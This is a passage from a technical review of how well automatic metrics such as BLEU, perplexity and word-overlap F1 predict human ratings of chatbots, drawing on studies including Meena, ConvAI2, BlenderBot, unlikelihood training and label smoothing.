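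In a small human evaluation, two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained with BLEU and with the reward model, without knowing which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%, including ties. The second annotator preferred the reward-trained model's answer in the remaining 47.5%, so if that annotator rated more than 5% of pairs as ties, the BLEU-trained model lost more often than it won.

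An earlier attempt to optimize for BLEU was less successful. Mostafazadeh and colleagues had their models generate several candidate questions, then chose among them using a formula with weights tuned to maximize BLEU. For their best model, people rated the model's own top-ranked question higher (2.28) than the one the formula chose (2.13). For the version that used only the photograph, the formula raised the rating from 1.86 to 2.06.

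BLEU can therefore be a useful training signal, but training a model on BLEU makes the metric a worse basis for comparing that model with others. A model trained to maximize BLEU against reference answers should get a higher BLEU score on similar references than an equally good model trained on human preferences.

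## Studies comparing perplexity with human ratings of whole systems

Perplexity has much stronger support from human ratings than BLEU does. The best evidence comes from Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that Google trained on 40 billion words of social media conversations. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* reports a very strong correlation between the perplexity of different versions of Meena and how people rated them. The best-known evidence against perplexity comes from the 2018 ConvAI2 chatbot competition, where the entry with by far the best perplexity lost to another entry when people judged the conversations. These results conflict mostly because they come from very different sets of systems.

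### The Meena study

Crowdworkers first judged whether each of Meena's replies was sensible, meaning that it made sense in the conversation and wasn't confusing, illogical or factually wrong. If a reply was sensible, they then judged whether it was also specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. A reply about Roger Federer would be both. A chatbot's sensibleness and specificity are the percentages of its replies judged sensible and specific, and SSA (the sensibleness and specificity average) is the mean of the two.

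The second question penalizes bland replies. Google's researchers tested a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers found 70% of its replies sensible but none specific, so its SSA was 35%. DialoGPT's SSA was 51%, although workers found only 62% of its replies sensible.

The researchers collected ratings in two settings. In the static setting, each version of Meena replied to the same 1,477 contexts of one to three turns, and five workers labelled each reply. In the interactive setting, workers had 100 free conversations with each version, lasting 14 to 28 turns, and labelled the chatbot's side. R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to another accounts for, came out as follows:

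| Rating compared with perplexity | R² |
|---|---|
| Sensibleness, static | 0.93 |
| Specificity, static | 0.94 |
| SSA, static | 0.94 |
| SSA, interactive | 0.93 |

An R² of 0.93 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about −0.96, which is negative because ratings rise as perplexity falls. The ratings were also fairly stable. The researchers evaluated the best version seven times in each setting, and its SSA had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in the static setting and 1 in the interactive one.

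The versions differed in their number of layers and attention heads, how long they had trained, and whether they used an ordinary Transformer or a variant called the Evolved Transformer. They all shared the same training data, vocabulary of 8,000 word pieces, and decoding method. To reply, each version sampled 20 candidates at a temperature of 0.88 and returned the one it gave the highest probability.

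The training objective was also nearly constant, except that some versions learned from soft labels. With soft labels, the target at each step is another model's probabilities for all possible tokens instead of the single token that the person used. This is a mild change, because a good model's probabilities approximate the human distribution. The published correlations pool both kinds of version, so they are weak evidence about using perplexity to compare models across the two objectives, and no evidence about models trained with repetition penalties or on preferences.

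The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and an interactive SSA of 72%, compared with 86% for people. Google's researchers suggested that lower perplexity might be enough to close the gap, but said nobody knew whether the trend would continue. They also tested four other chatbots in conversation. Mitsuku and Cleverbot, which relied on hand-designed components, both scored 56%, DialoGPT scored 48% and XiaoIce 31%. The correlation between perplexity and SSA doesn't include any of these four. DialoGPT's score also depends partly on Google's choices, because DialoGPT's developers hadn't released their decoding program and the researchers had to write their own.

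### What decoding did for Meena

The same study provides good evidence that perplexity does not capture everything that affects human ratings. After measuring the correlation, the researchers improved the best version without retraining it. Sampling only from the 40 most probable tokens, at a temperature of 1.0, raised its SSA from 72% to 74%. About a third of its conversations had also become repetitive towards the end, so the researchers added a rule that discarded any candidate reply sharing a long sequence with an earlier turn. This raised SSA to 79%. Together, the two changes closed half the gap between the original score and the human score, while perplexity stayed at 10.2.

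The number of candidates mattered even more. In the static setting, drawing 20 candidates and keeping the most probable one gave an SSA about 10 points higher than drawing a single reply. Choosing more probable replies helped only up to a point, though. Drawing 400 candidates made the replies less sensible than drawing 20, even though the best of 400 will usually be more probable than the best of 20.

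The researchers illustrate the problem by listing ten sampled replies and ten beam-search replies from the same model to the question "Why do you like the ocean?". The sampled replies include one about snorkeling and studying marine biology in Hawaii, and another from someone born in the desert. Seven of the beam-search replies are variations on "I don't like the ocean, I love it", and the other three begin by asking "Why don't you like the ocean?", which reverses the question. The model assigned far higher probabilities to the beam-search replies. Their highest length-adjusted log-probability score was −1.70, compared with −12.98 for the sampled replies.

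### The ConvAI2 competition

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which 23 entrants built chatbots that could play an assigned character, as people do in the PersonaChat data. The organizers first ranked the chatbots by perplexity, word-overlap F1 and Hits@1, which is how often a model picks the true next turn over 19 random ones. Paid workers then had 100 short conversations with each finalist and rated how much they enjoyed talking to it from 1 to 4.

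| Team | Perplexity | Hits@1 (%) | F1 | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | none | 17.1 | 17.77 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | none | 64.8 | none | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 13.8 | 16.91 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | none | 16.01 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | none | 18.39 | 1.60 |

In the ConvAI2 competition, Hugging Face had the best score of the 23 entrants on every automatic metric. Its perplexity was little more than half that of the next best team, but Lost in Conversation won the grand prize, which was decided by human ratings, by a clear margin. Humans who took the chatbot's role scored 3.48 out of 4.

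Lost in Conversation had no perplexity score, so this result doesn't prove that perplexity ranks chatbots wrongly, though it is often taken as proof. Its model generated text, so someone could have calculated a perplexity, which might have been higher or lower than 16.28. For the four finalists that had a score, the perplexity ranking is close to the human one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.8 when lower perplexity counts as better. One in six random orders would match the human ranking at least as well, so this is only weak evidence in perplexity's favor. Dinan and colleagues say that the competition produced too little data to measure correlations in depth.

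The evidence against F1 is much stronger. Across the five finalists with an F1 score, its Spearman correlation with enjoyment is only 0.2. A retrieval program that the organizers supplied as a baseline had an F1 of 11.9, lower than any finalist's, but people rated it 2.44, level with the third-placed team. The organizers also strung together frequent words from the training data to make the reply "i am you to do and your is like". A chatbot that always gave this reply had an F1 of 19.6 on the hidden test set, beating every entrant, including Hugging Face at 19.5.

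The competition didn't use BLEU, so the nonsense sentence isn't direct evidence about BLEU. BLEU-1 has the same weakness, but the sentence would score almost zero on BLEU-4 because people hardly ever write any of its four-word sequences.

### Why people preferred the other chatbot

To check whether the human result was a fluke, two of the organizers reread a random sample of the conversations and rated each one without knowing which model had taken part.

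| Rater | Hugging Face | Lost in Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original workers | 2.80 | 3.29 |
| First blind rater | 2.47 | 2.78 |
| Second blind rater | 2.00 | 2.71 |

Both blind raters agreed with the workers and complained in their notes that Hugging Face's chatbot asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, the chatbot began a reply with a question word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, while people did so only 12 times. Repetition doesn't explain the result, because the winner repeated three-word phrases more often than Hugging Face's chatbot did. Dinan and colleagues tentatively conclude that Hugging Face lost the prize because its chatbot asked too many questions.

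Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model asks too many questions, because the test conversations are between two people, and the model never has to continue one in which it has already asked four questions. The problem may also come partly from decoding. If questions are the most predictable kind of turn, a method that favors the most probable reply will overuse them, just as greedy decoding overuses common words.

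*TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019) describes Hugging Face's entry, which started from the published weights of GPT, an early OpenAI language model. Lost in Conversation's entry was also based on GPT, but that team added Reddit comments and everyday written conversations to its training data. Hugging Face trained on PersonaChat with an added loss term that taught a classifier to tell the true next turn from random ones. During decoding, the classifier helped choose among the candidates from a small beam search. Giving it more weight in that choice made replies stick more closely to the assigned character and reduced their variety, without affecting perplexity.

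Wolf and colleagues also suggest that their perplexity was so low for open-ended conversation because many PersonaChat conversations open with the same greetings and people often copy from the character descriptions they were given. Predicting such text well lowers a chatbot's perplexity but doesn't make it more enjoyable to talk to. Dinan and colleagues saw many of the competing models repeat their character descriptions almost word for word, and suspect that this made the conversations less engaging.

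### Reconciling the two results

The versions of Meena differed mainly in how well they had learned the same task. A version with higher perplexity was smaller, less thoroughly trained or less efficient, and because every version used the same decoding method, its weaker predictions led directly to worse replies. The ConvAI2 teams, by contrast, chose their own training data, architectures, additional loss terms and decoding methods, any of which could change a chatbot's replies without a matching change in its perplexity.

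The human ratings also measured different things. Meena's raters judged one reply at a time, while ConvAI2's workers rated the whole conversation. A chatbot that asked a relevant question at every turn could get a high SSA while being tiresome to talk to, because a relevant question is usually both sensible and specific. Still, workers who labelled single replies in a live conversation did notice some faults that build up over time, since removing repetition between turns raised Meena's SSA by 5 points.

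### BlenderBot: one perplexity, very different ratings

An experiment by Facebook's AI laboratory isolates decoding more cleanly than either of those studies. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan et al., 2020) describes BlenderBot, a family of models trained on 1.5 billion Reddit comments and then fine-tuned on smaller collections of conversations that display personality, knowledge and empathy. Ordinary beam search produced short replies, so the researchers required each reply to reach a minimum number of tokens.

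To test this, they had copies of each model talk to each other. Evaluators read two such conversations side by side and answered the question "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?". Each comparison had about 140 trials. The model with 2.7 billion parameters competed against itself, with and without a minimum length:

| Minimum length | Preferred to the same model without a minimum |
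|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 52% |
| 10 tokens | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 83% |
| 40 tokens | 82% |

Both sides of every comparison have identical perplexity. A preference of 83% to 17% is larger than most of the differences Roller and colleagues found between separately trained models.

The researchers then collected conversations between people and several of their models, and had evaluators compare them with the Meena conversations that Google had published. The models below share a vocabulary, so their perplexities are comparable. The figures are averages over the four conversation datasets used for fine-tuning.

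| Model | Perplexity | Preferred to Meena for a long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, Reddit only | 13.71 | 53% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, no minimum length | 8.98 | 50% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, minimum of 20 tokens | 8.98 | 75% |
| 9.4 billion, fine-tuned | 8.59 | 67% |

Google had released only some of Meena's conversations, after removing toxic ones, which could make Meena look better than it was. But every row uses the same Meena conversations, so this shouldn't affect comparisons between them. The minimum length also raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's share from 46% to 65% when evaluators chose which speaker sounded more human. On the question about a long conversation, the minimum length raised the model's share from 21% to 49% when its conversations were compared with those between two people.

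Fine-tuning improved both perplexity and human preference, which supports using perplexity to track training within a model family. But the largest model, which had the lowest perplexity, did worse against Meena than the smaller model did, and it lost to the smaller model 44% to 56% when the two were compared directly. That margin could be due to chance if the comparison had only about 140 trials. The two models did about equally well against Meena on sounding human, at 66% and 65%. Roller and colleagues say only that the correlation "is not straightforward".

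Part of the benefit may come from length itself. The average reply grew from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, compared with 18.0 for people talking to each other and 10.4 for Meena. Other decoding choices mattered much less once the minimum length was in place. Beam search that kept ten partial replies did not differ significantly from wider or narrower beams, top-k sampling or Meena's method. The choice of sampling over beam search for Meena therefore isn't a general rule, since beam search did about as well once it could no longer choose very short replies.

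Decoding can affect whether people significantly prefer one model to another. Roller and colleagues also built "retrieve and refine" models, which look up a human-written reply and take it into account when writing their own. The smallest of these had a perplexity of 14.16, slightly worse than the 13.76 of the corresponding ordinary model. Without a minimum length, people significantly preferred the retrieve-and-refine model. With a minimum length for both, which doesn't change either model's perplexity, its lead shrank to 56% against 44% and was no longer significant.

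### Decoding in a weaker model

The best decoding method may depend on the model. In *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (2019), Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues used a much weaker network, trained on film subtitles, to generate ten replies to each of 100 lines of film dialogue. Workers said whether each reply was fluent, adequate and interesting.

| Source of replies | Fluent | Adequate | Interesting |
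|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 55% | 30% | 39% |
| Sampling from the top ten tokens | 75% | 42% | 39% |
| Beam search | 95% | 62% | 34% |
| The original film line | 80% | 73% | 64% |

Here beam search was clearly better than plain sampling on fluency and adequacy, and somewhat worse on interest. Google's researchers argue that sampling at a high temperature works only for a model with low perplexity, because a weaker model gives too much probability to wrong words. This could explain both results, and would mean that perplexity matters partly because it affects which decoding methods are usable.

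The "Ppl" column in the table from Ippolito and colleagues gives the perplexity of the network's own replies, from 4.0 for beam search to 68.0 for plain sampling. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) cites four papers, including those on Meena and BlenderBot, as evidence that a new generation method can change human ratings dramatically while perplexity stays almost the same.

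### Evidence from later language models

Chat models have changed a lot since 2020, but studies comparing their perplexity with human ratings of conversation are hard to find. Most recent work uses test scores or LLM judges instead.

Within one model family, perplexity can be more sensitive than an LLM judge. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned copies of base models, including Qwen3.5-9B, on training examples grouped by different measures of quality. The copies' validation perplexities usually separated clearly, while their judge scores mostly overlapped. The study attributes the overlap to the early stage of training. One group of examples gave Qwen a clearly lower perplexity than the other groups on one dataset, and its judge scores were near the top in all four combinations of model and dataset. These results fit the Meena study, since the copies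 of each model differed only in their training examples.

But the relationship can reverse even within a single training run. *LIMA* (2023) describes a chatbot made by fine-tuning the language model LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. As training went on, perplexity on 2,000 held-out answers from the website Stack Exchange got worse, while ChatGPT's ratings of the chatbot's replies rose. The researchers therefore chose the final version by inspecting its answers to 50 questions instead of using perplexity. Repeated passes over so few examples probably made the model overconfident, which worsens perplexity without necessarily harming the replies. Meena's versions learned from 867 million examples, and its researchers took steps to prevent overfitting, so this problem was less likely there.

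Reinforcement learning may also weaken the link between perplexity and human ratings. For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from scratch, then put many of them through fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised one 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics from 22.0% to 27.8%. Qi and colleagues found that long reinforcement learning mainly made models more confident in answers they could already reach, and reduced the number of problems they solved at least once in 16 attempts. This greater confidence could improve the answers people see while worsening perplexity on solutions worded differently. That is a conjecture, because the researchers judged the finished models by accuracy and a reward model's scores. They also tested the models on reasoning problems, and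 people may value other things in conversation.

An apparent counterexample is *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, in which Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned more than 1,000 models and reported that perplexity "consistently predicts" how effective the fine-tuning is. But they compare it with another predictor, the similarity between the training data and the test, so their perplexity seems to describe how well a dataset suits a model, not how well the finished model predicts human replies. If so, it could help researchers choose training data without being a fair way to rank the resulting chatbots.

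Comparisons across model families have produced mixed results. In *Ranking LLMs by compression*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how far five language models could compress text, which depends on the same log-probabilities as perplexity. Models that compressed better also tended to be better at completing sentences, answering questions and working out what pronouns refer to. This is modest support for ranking dialogue models by perplexity, because the study covered only five models and included no ratings of conversations. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, one diffusion model's generated perplexity was 4.6 times better than another's at a particular setting, but an automated judge found no gain in quality. The model with the better score often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, which are easy to predict. This result doesn't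 contradict the one on compression, because generated perplexity measures how predictable a model's own output is, not how well the model predicts existing text.

Model size may explain much of perplexity's success across model families, because larger models usually have both lower perplexity and higher test scores. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, removed this factor by comparing 50 models with 1 billion parameters each. The models differed in their training data and in which of seven objectives they were trained on. Some learned to predict the next token, some to fill in missing stretches of text, and others to do both. Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same tasks and checked, for all 1,225 pairs, whether the model with lower perplexity before fine-tuning did better afterwards.

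| Measure before fine-tuning | Common sense | Questions with documents supplied | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing stretches | 70% | 62% | 61% |

Ordinary perplexity picked the better of two models on question-answering tests less than half the time, probably because it favored models trained only to predict the next token, while training to fill in gaps prepared models better for these tests. Perplexity on the missing stretches of text favored the gap-filling models more often and was right more often. The researchers measured perplexity on general text before the final stage of training and did not test the models as chatbots, so these success rates don't carry over to chatbots.

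## Experiments that change the training objective and keep the rest fixed

The most direct test of BLEU and perplexity is to train the same network on the same conversations with two different objectives, then ask people which of the two models they prefer. A score that works across objectives should usually favor the model people prefer. Researchers have run many experiments close to this design, but mostly to promote a new objective, so few report an overlap score, perplexity and human judgments together. The most complete results come from unlikelihood training.

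### Penalizing overused words

Li, Roller and colleagues took a Transformer pretrained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples and fine-tuned it on the ConvAI2 conversations by maximum likelihood. This baseline overused common words, which make up 40% of human usage but made up 49.1% of its replies. The researchers then trained four copies of the baseline further, each with a different weight on a penalty for overused words.

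For the human comparison, people chatted with the models for eight turns. Judges then compared conversations with the baseline to conversations with a penalized copy, answering the same question about a long conversation that the BlenderBot study used.

| Penalty weight | Perplexity | Word-overlap F1 | Share of common words | Judges' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 11.4 | 0.199 | 49.1% | |
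| 1 | 11.4 | 0.200 | 48.3% | not significant |
| 10 | 11.9 | 0.201 | 45.9% | penalized copy |
| 100 | 12.5 | 0.190 | 43.0% | penalized copy |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 0.174 | 39.9% | not significant |

Two of the comparisons have a clear winner, and in both the losing model has better perplexity. The losing model also has a better F1 at a weight of 100. At a weight of 10, the winning model has a better F1, but only by 0.002.

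The copy with a weight of 1,000 matches the human share of common words almost exactly, yet judges did not clearly prefer it. Its perplexity is 26% above the baseline's, compared with 4% and 10% for the two copies they did clearly prefer. A large rise in perplexity may therefore be a useful warning that a penalty has damaged a model, even if a small rise is not. That is a guess from a single model, though, and a result that is not significant doesn't mean that people liked the two models equally. Each comparison had about 200 judgments and the threshold was p < 0.01, so a copy needed about 60% of the votes for a significant result, and one that 55% of people preferred would usually have fallen short.

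The F1 scores are also hard to compare with the human judgments because the main experiments used greedy decoding, while the conversations that people judged came from beam search with a rule against repeating three-word sequences. F1 might have matched the judgments better if it had been computed on replies produced in the same way. Perplexity doesn't depend on decoding, so this difference can't explain why it failed to match them.

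Li, Roller and colleagues also tried to fix the vocabulary of the baseline without retraining it, by using nucleus sampling instead of greedy decoding:

| Decoding of the baseline | Perplexity | Word-overlap F1 | Share of common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 11.4 | 0.199 | 49.1% |
| Nucleus, 30% of the probability | 11.4 | 0.180 | 45.2% |
| Nucleus, 50% | 11.4 | 0.160 | 42.5% |
| Nucleus, 60% | 11.4 | 0.151 | 41.1% |
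| Unrestricted sampling | 11.4 | 0.141 | 39.4% |

F1 falls by almost a third while perplexity stays the same. The researchers count this in favor of unlikelihood training, because a penalty weight of 100 gives about the same share of common words as 50% nucleus sampling but a higher F1 (0.190 compared with 0.160). But Martins and colleagues found on PersonaChat that F1 tends to be higher for greedy decoding whether or not people like the replies. No judges in this experiment compared the sampled replies with those from unlikelihood training.

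### Penalizing repetition and copying

The same researchers used unlikelihood training to penalize repetition within a reply. The clearest result comes from ELI5, a collection of questions with long written answers, so it concerns explanations more than conversation. In a typical baseline answer, 61.7% of the word sequences were duplicates, compared with 1% in human answers. The penalty cut this to 5.5%, and judges significantly preferred the new answers in 150 trials. F1 rose from 0.130 to 0.183, but perplexity got slightly worse, from 21.0 to 21.4. F1 measures word overlap, so it can detect repeated phrases, which add words that match nothing in the reference answer. Perplexity can't detect them because it is measured by having the model predict the reference answer, so the model never continues from its own repetitions.

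F1 works less well as a guide to copying. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker can consult encyclopedia passages, the baseline model copied 44.1% of its word sequences from those passages, while people copied 16.0%. A penalty on copying reduced the model's share to 22.9%, but F1 fell from 0.368 to 0.346 and perplexity rose from 8.3 to 8.8. Both scores were therefore better for the model that copied far more than people do. People reuse some of the passage too, so a model that copies a lot of it will probably match some of their words. Nobody asked judges which version they preferred.

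### Contradictions

Li, Roller and colleagues tested whether a dialogue model gives contradictory replies a low probability. Their test pairs a statement with a second sentence that follows from it, is neutral towards it or contradicts it. After "I do not like running though", for example, the baseline gave the contradictory "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and the consistent "I despise running" 29.9, so it predicted the contradiction better.

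They then trained a model to give the contradictions a low probability and the other sentences a high one:

| Text scored | Baseline perplexity | After unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that follow from the statement | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Neutral sentences | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Contradictions | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Ordinary ConvAI2 replies | 11.4 | 11.9 |

The baseline gave a neutral sentence lower perplexity than a contradiction only 18% of the time. After training with the changed objective, the figure was 78%. For a ten-token contradiction, a rise in perplexity from 12.5 to 248.9 means that the probability the model assigns to it fell by a factor of about ten trillion. For an ordinary human reply of the same length, the probability fell by a factor of about 1.5. The perplexity in a results table is computed only on ordinary replies, in which people seldom contradict themselves, so it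 barely changes.

The effect was smaller when the sentences continued whole conversations. Perplexity rose from 35.9 to 63.5 on contradictions and fell from 45.1 to 40.3 on neutral replies, while ordinary perplexity rose to 11.8. The baseline never trained on the sentence pairs, so this experiment changed the data as well as the objective. Some of the improvement may come from the extra examples of consistent replies. The test measures the probability of sentences that someone else wrote, so it doesn't show how often either model contradicts itself in conversation or whether people noticed a difference.

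### Reinforcement learning for longer conversations

Li, Monroe and colleagues compared three models trained on film subtitles. The first used maximum likelihood. The second, the mutual-information model, also favored replies from which the preceding message could be guessed, which made replies like "I don't know" less likely. The third started from a version trained for mutual information and was then trained on conversations with a copy of itself, with rewards for replies that were hard to answer with a stock phrase, differed from its own previous turn, and fitted the conversation.

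They left BLEU and perplexity out of their main evaluation because the system did not aim at the most probable reply, but a footnote gives BLEU for 2,500 message–reply pairs with one reference each:

| Model | BLEU (0 to 100) | Turns before a simulated conversation stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.17 | 2.68 |
| Mutual information | 1.44 | 3.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.28 | 4.48 |

The count of turns is weak evidence for the reinforcement-learning model. A conversation counted as stalled when a model produced one of eight dull phrases or repeated itself, and the rewards discouraged much the same things. The human comparisons are more independent. Three judges looked at each item and compared the reinforcement-learning model with the mutual-information model:

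| What judges compared | Reinforcement learning better | Mutual information better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, overall quality | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single replies, ease of answering | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Five-turn conversations, overall quality | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The mutual-information model scores higher on BLEU than the reinforcement-learning model but loses to it by a wide margin on whole conversations. The two are close on single replies, and the small difference in BLEU isn't obviously wrong. When asked "How old are you?", the mutual-information model replied "I'm 16", and the reinforcement-learning model replied "I'm 16, why are you asking?". The added question keeps the conversation going but is unlikely to match anything in a recorded reply.

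This experiment also has weaknesses. The mutual-information model chose its replies by reranking a list of candidates, while the other two used ordinary beam search, so decoding differed as well as training. The judges read conversations between two copies of a model instead of talking to it. They never compared the plain model with either of the others, so we don't know whether they would have ranked it last, as BLEU did. The BLEU scores were between 1 and 2 out of 100, and scores that low depend on a small number of matching phrases.

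Li, Monroe and colleagues give no perplexities. They state in a footnote that BLEU and perplexity are highly correlated in text generation, which would make perplexity redundant. But experiments with label smoothing show that one can improve while the other gets worse.

### Label smoothing in translation

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, reports that label smoothing "hurts perplexity, as the model learns to be more unsure" but improves BLEU. The evidence is a set of English-to-German translation models that differ only in how much probability the training target moves away from the correct token:

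| Probability moved | Perplexity | BLEU (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 25.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 0.2 | 5.47 | 25.7 |

Perplexity rises by 5% and 17%, within the respective limits of 11% and 25% for an ideal smoothed model. BLEU improves by only about half a point, but this still matters here because BLEU is a far better guide to quality in translation than in conversation.

Miscalibrated confidence explains only part of the disagreement between perplexity and BLEU under label smoothing. If smoothing worsened perplexity only by making the model underconfident, without changing which words it ranks highest, adjusting the temperature should remove the difference. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) tested this on translation models. The model trained without smoothing predicted the human translations better at every temperature tried, but the smoothed model still had the better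 BLEU. Adjusting the temperature of the unsmoothed model raised its BLEU slightly, but not to the smoothed model's level. Reporting perplexity at each model's best temperature therefore wouldn't make the two scores agree.

### Label smoothing in dialogue

The results for dialogue are less clear. Saha, Das and Srihari (2021), in *Similarity Based Label Smoothing For Dialogue Generation*, trained small Transformers on DailyDialog and on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations. They used two loss functions, cross-entropy and KL divergence, with these BLEU scores out of 100:

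| Data and loss | No smoothing | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, cross-entropy | 1.66 | 1.85 | 1.73 |
| DailyDialog, KL divergence | 1.95 | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| EmpatheticDialogues, cross-entropy | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.19 |
| EmpatheticDialogues, KL divergence | 2.27 | 2.17 | 2.28 |

Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by the entropy of the training target, which is a constant and is zero without smoothing. The two DailyDialog models trained without smoothing therefore had the same objective, yet their BLEU scores differ by 0.28. That gap is larger than any effect of smoothing in the table, where smoothing appears to help with one loss and hurt with the other. It is also at least as large as many published gains in dialogue BLEU. Saha and colleagues suggest that the constant slows learning, but adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradients. Chance differences between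 training runs, or some detail of the software, are more likely explanations for the gap.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) ran a broader comparison in *Diversifying Dialog Generation via Adaptive Label Smoothing*. They trained the same network separately with ten objectives and decoded all ten models greedily. At each word, their own method, AdaLabel, smooths more when the model is less confident, and gives the probability taken from the reference word to words that a small helper network rates as plausible. Three annotators compared AdaLabel's replies with those of each rival on 200 messages. The table gives AdaLabel's lead, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, so a smaller lead means a better rival.

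| Rival objective, on DailyDialog | BLEU-2 (0 to 100) | AdaLabel's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood penalty on frequent words | 10.83 | 7.8 |
| Negative training, a similar penalty | 9.83 | 9.2 |
| Less weight on words already well predicted | 9.74 | 4.5 |
| Penalty on overconfidence | 9.06 | 10.5 |
| Less weight on common words | 8.78 | 6.7 |
| Different penalties for different wrong words | 8.30 | 0.8 |
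| Label smoothing | 7.98 | 2.7 |
| Prediction split by word frequency | 7.78 | 7.7 |
| Plain maximum likelihood | 7.56 | 17.0 |

AdaLabel's lead does not grow steadily down the table, as it would if BLEU ranked objectives well. The Spearman correlation between a rival's BLEU-2 and its result against AdaLabel is about −0.05 across the nine objectives, and about −0.23 in the same experiment on film subtitles. Nine points can't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, and many of the leads are too close together for 600 judgments to separate. On DailyDialog, BLEU-2 and the judgments do agree at the extremes. Plain maximum likelihood is last on both measures, and AdaLabel, with a BLEU-2 of 17.42, beat or tied with every rival. Adding AdaLabel to the ranking raises the two correlations to about 0.24 and 0.12.

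Ordinary label smoothing scored higher on BLEU-2 than plain maximum likelihood on both datasets and with all three decoding methods Wang and colleagues tried, so it probably does raise BLEU in this study. But the size of the BLEU gain is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. BLEU-2 rose less on DailyDialog (by 0.42) than on film subtitles (by 1.31), yet AdaLabel's lead shrank much more on DailyDialog, from 17.0 points to 2.7, than on film subtitles, where it went from 6.3 to 5.3.

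The ranking also depends on decoding. On film subtitles, AdaLabel has the highest BLEU-2 of all ten objectives with greedy decoding, but the lowest when each token is sampled from the ten most probable.

### A latent-variable model

*A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* compares VHRED with HRED, the same kind of network without the latent variable, on Twitter conversations. The two models are unusually well matched because VHRED started from the trained HRED, although VHRED also had more training and extra parameters. The researchers used human judgments instead of word-overlap scores because Liu and colleagues had found that such scores had little relation to quality.

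| Comparison | Context | VHRED preferred | Rival preferred | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHRED and HRED | at least 20 tokens | 42.0% | 31.9% | 26.2% |
| VHRED and HRED | at least 80 tokens | 41.5% | 29.4% | 29.1% |
| VHRED and LSTM | at least 20 tokens | 32.3% | 42.5% | 25.2% |
| VHRED and LSTM | at least 80 tokens | 41.9% | 36.8% | 21.3% |

People preferred VHRED to HRED in both settings. In the study by Park and colleagues, VHRED's likelihood bound on Ubuntu chats was almost equal to HRED's exact likelihood. The two results come from different conversations and separately trained models, so they can't be combined into a proper test, but they suggest that people can see a difference that the likelihood bound hardly reflects.

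The LSTM, a simpler network without a separate component for the conversation's history, beat VHRED when the shorter contexts were included but lost to it on long ones. *Generative Deep Neural Networks for Dialogue* (2016) attributes the LSTM's success to generic replies, which are acceptable in almost any conversation. This fits Lowe and colleagues' warning that people often rate generic replies highly.

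Zhao and colleagues tried to adapt BLEU to models that can give many different replies to one message. They sampled several replies and collected several references for each conversation. Precision is the average of each reply's best match with any reference, and recall is the average of each reference's best match with any reply. A model that always gives the same safe answer may do well on precision but will do badly on recall. The models they compared still differed in decoding as well as training, because the ordinary model sampled every word, while the latent-variable models sampled only the latent variable and then decoded greedily.

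### Preference training

Preference training is now the most important case, because almost every widely used chatbot has gone through it. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the perplexity of Llama 2 and OLMo base models with that of chat models made from them by preference training, either by the same developers or by others. The preference-trained models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine collections of text tested, which included encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, news, instructions and conversations with chat assistants.

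The result for conversations is the most relevant, because chat models learn from similar material. But two of the three conversation collections contain replies that earlier language models wrote, so only the third, OASST1, measures how well a model predicts human replies. Li, Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned both kinds of model on each collection and tested them again. The base models kept their advantage, so an unfamiliar style that a little training can correct doesn't fully explain the gap.

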